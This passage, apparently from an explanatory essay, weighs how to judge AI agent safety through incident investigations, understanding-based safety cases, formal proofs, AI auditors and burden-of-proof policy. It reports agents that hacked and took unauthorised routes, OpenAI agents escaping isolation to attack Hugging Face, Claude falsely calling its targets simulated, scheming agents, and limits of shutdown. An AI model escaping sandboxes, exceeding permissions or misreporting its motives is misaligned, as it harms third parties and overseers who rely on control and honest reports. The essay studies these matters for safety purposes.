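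The answers would reduce uncertainty about propensity, the term in the formula that people know least about. They could also settle disputes that more incidents alone would leave open. Melanie Mitchell attributes the summer's attacks to people telling the agents to hack. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn emphasises that agents from several developers repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised when those looked useful. If Mitchell is right, the behaviour should mostly disappear when the task doesn't involve hacking. If the tendency is as general as Hobbhahn fears, it should also appear in unrelated work, such as closing a company's books. A member of a UK AISI team argues in *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs* that researchers need a model of how an AI makes decisions if they want to test theories of misalignment and not just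 collect examples of bad behaviour.

The most convincing result would come from an experiment that METR suggests for the most thorough investigations. Researchers would remove the training data suspected of causing a behaviour, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour goes away. Retraining a leading model could be very expensive, and results from a smaller version might not carry over.

The Decoder reports that METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, with access to the models, complete transcripts, staff and training data. A month later, OpenAI allowed Wijk and colleagues six days, which was too short to trace the behaviour back through training.

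*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* depended on OpenAI's consent. One reader praised the work but objected that the investigators' access to future incidents depends on the company's goodwill. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in specialists such as METR, because no agency now has both the mandate and the expertise. Such a body would still have to avoid settling on the first plausible cause. An agent's own account of its motives is poor evidence, as Anthropic learned when it accepted Claude's statements that its targets were simulated.

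### Understanding as evidence

Engineers don't have to test a bridge with every possible load, because they understand why it stands up. If developers understood their agents equally well, they could predict what the agents would do in untested situations. Safety cases are supposed to demonstrate such understanding. For a long time, a good safety case was reasonable evidence of it, because people who didn't understand a system could hardly have written one.

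Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that a coherent safety case is no longer reliable evidence that a person has thought it through, because companies are in a hurry and AI models can write one. They propose that the person who approves an agent should also have to show that they understand the argument for its safety.

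The decision-maker would write a statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each, they would show that they can explain it, reason about it, predict what would change under different conditions, challenge it and revise it. They could, for example, defend the case without help from an AI and respond to a plausible but flawed argument that an AI has produced. They would also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. It may be harmless not to know how a test works internally if only its result matters, but they would have reason to wait if they didn't know whether a crucial assumption was true.

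Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write software for its robots, which work alongside people. They considered the danger that the agent might be scheming, or secretly working towards its own goals. They started from a safety case published by Google DeepMind, but dropped its justification for relying on oversight of the agent's code and had to develop their own.

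Part of their case relies on being able to shut the agent down, and they list three objections about timing. Time passes between detecting a problem and responding to it. The agent's capabilities may grow during the period the safety claim covers. Some of the agent's code may already be in robots the company has sold, and shutting down the agent won't remove it. The last objection applies to many agents, because their work remains after they are shut down.

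The exercise changed the proposed system and the decision as well as the paperwork, which is a good sign. But the researchers played the roles themselves, and they haven't yet tested whether their questions can be used to distinguish a decision-maker who understands from one who has only prepared well. They also warn that a very coherent case can be a bad sign, because people may have left out facts that don't fit. The best protection is to ask for predictions that could fail. For example, someone who understands why an agent behaves well should be able to predict the conditions under which it will stop doing so.

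### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers want mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right, or that the chance of a violation is below some bound.

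A proof is attractive because it covers every case the world model describes, including those too rare to appear in any test. A proven bound of one in a billion would be far tighter than any the rule of three could provide. A proof also doesn't depend on whether the AI recognises a test or wants to deceive anyone.

The usual objection is that real environments resist specification. If *ε* is the proven bound and *δ* is the chance that the world model or the specification is wrong in a way that matters, then

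*chance of harm ≤ ε + δ*

With ε at one in a billion and δ at 1%, the guarantee only limits the risk to about 1%. For example, in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation through a software flaw that nobody knew about. A world model that assumed the isolation worked would have supported a valid proof of a false conclusion. Specifications are also hard to write. Hong and colleagues could turn only three quarters of their requirements into rules that software could enforce, even though their agents had narrow jobs. Nobody has a formal definition of "harm" for an agent that answers emails from strangers.

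This objection is strong against guarantees for a general-purpose agent in the open world, but weaker against guarantees for the controls around it. Engineers can specify what a sandbox or payment limit should do much more easily than they can specify good behaviour. A proof that isolation software has no flaws of a certain kind would have been valuable in July. Proofs are likely to become easier to produce as AI models get better at mathematics, but people will still have to decide whether the world model and the specification are right.

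### Who can judge the evidence?

Competent reviewers have to assess all of this evidence, and there may soon be too much for people to read. Developers already use AI models to search transcripts and review research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models have good enough judgement for one such task, choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals.

An AI model wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers' preferences were confident and consistent. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the weakest of the frontier models that Anthropic tested agreed about 41%.

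With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 cases out of 20, so even the best score, 60%, is weak evidence of skill. The finding that the models judge proposals worse than experienced researchers do is more reliable, because 60% is well below the researchers' estimated 77%.

A reader of *TASTE* suggested that the comparison may be unfair, because the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements and the models apparently could not. The labels also record which research experts preferred, not which turned out to be useful, so a model could disagree with the experts and be right. The 77% for humans comes from pairs chosen because people tended to agree on them. Experts would agree less on ordinary proposals, and probably on ordinary safety cases too.

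Models can also fail at simpler review tasks. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes one researcher's test of Gemini 3.0 Pro on documents with planted errors. The model missed errors even when it reviewed one document at a time, did far worse with batches, and confidently reported errors that weren't there. It caught the most plausible errors least often. The test covered one older model, with a single scored run per condition, but it takes little effort to run. Any company that uses AI to search its transcripts could plant known incidents in them and report how many the search finds.

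Even then, someone should read the auditor's reasons. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of AI auditors for code and scientific data, notes that auditors still get credit for catching a faulty item when they flag it for the wrong reason. Two human raters checked the reasons independently, and their agreement was only 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people disagree this much about whether an auditor understood a fault in code, they will find it even harder to agree on whether it understood an agent's motives.

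### Who has to prove what?

Because the evidence will stay incomplete for years, much depends on who carries the burden of proof. Developers could be required to show that an agent is safe enough before they release it, as with a new medicine, or they could be allowed to release it unless someone shows that it is dangerous, as with most software.

American lawmakers have proposed rules at several points between the two. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, six House members from both parties proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them to accredited independent auditors, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026). A separate AI Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt a model. A September bill would have the standards agency NIST write security standards for agents within a year, though these would be voluntary for most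 organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the far end, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar developers from building systems that surpass human cognition. An opinion piece in Common Dreams calls that impulse understandable but favours limiting what agents may do in the world, with mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation before deployment.

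The best argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they control the evidence. They have the models, the transcripts and the staff, and they decide whether outsiders get access. Requiring developers to prove safety gives them a reason to find better ways to measure it, whereas requiring critics to prove danger rewards developers for not investigating their own agents. Public Citizen's *Congressional Open Letter* (2026) also argues on grounds of fairness that, without enforceable standards, the public and other organisations bear the risks of tests that private companies choose to run.

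The best argument against making developers prove that their safeguards are adequate is that none could meet a strict version of that burden. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If regulators demanded proof that the chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million, they would in effect ban capable agents. People would lose any benefits from those agents, less careful developers elsewhere might take the lead, and researchers would lose evidence that comes only from real use.

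A simple calculation shows how the two errors trade off. Let *B* be the cost of holding back an agent whose safeguards are adequate, and *H* the cost of releasing one whose safeguards are not. Releasing the agent is better on average if the chance that its safeguards are inadequate is below

*B ÷ (B + H)*

If a delay and a failure would each cost $1 million, as might be true of an agent that books meeting rooms, the developer can release the agent when it is slightly more than 50% sure that the safeguards will work. If a delay would cost $1 billion and a failure $99 billion, the developer needs to be 99% sure. For irreversible harm, the loss from a failure, H, may be so large that no available evidence would be enough. Supporters of a ban accept that conclusion, while their opponents take it as a sign that the estimate of H is wrong.

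The formula supports requiring stronger evidence as an agent gains more authority. A company might need only modest evidence to release an agent that drafts payments, but much more before letting it send them. The company could also gather evidence while the agent's mistakes do less harm. But this assumes that companies can recognise the dangerous step before they take it, and they may not. UK AISI gave its agents open internet access because that had been acceptable with earlier models.

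Leaving the burden of proof on critics is a practical problem even for people who think the risk is small. A failure that occurs once in 36,500 attempts takes, on average, that many attempts to appear, and outsiders can't run them without the developer's help. The first convincing proof of danger is therefore likely to be a real incident, and the victim may be a company like Hugging Face that had no part in the decision.
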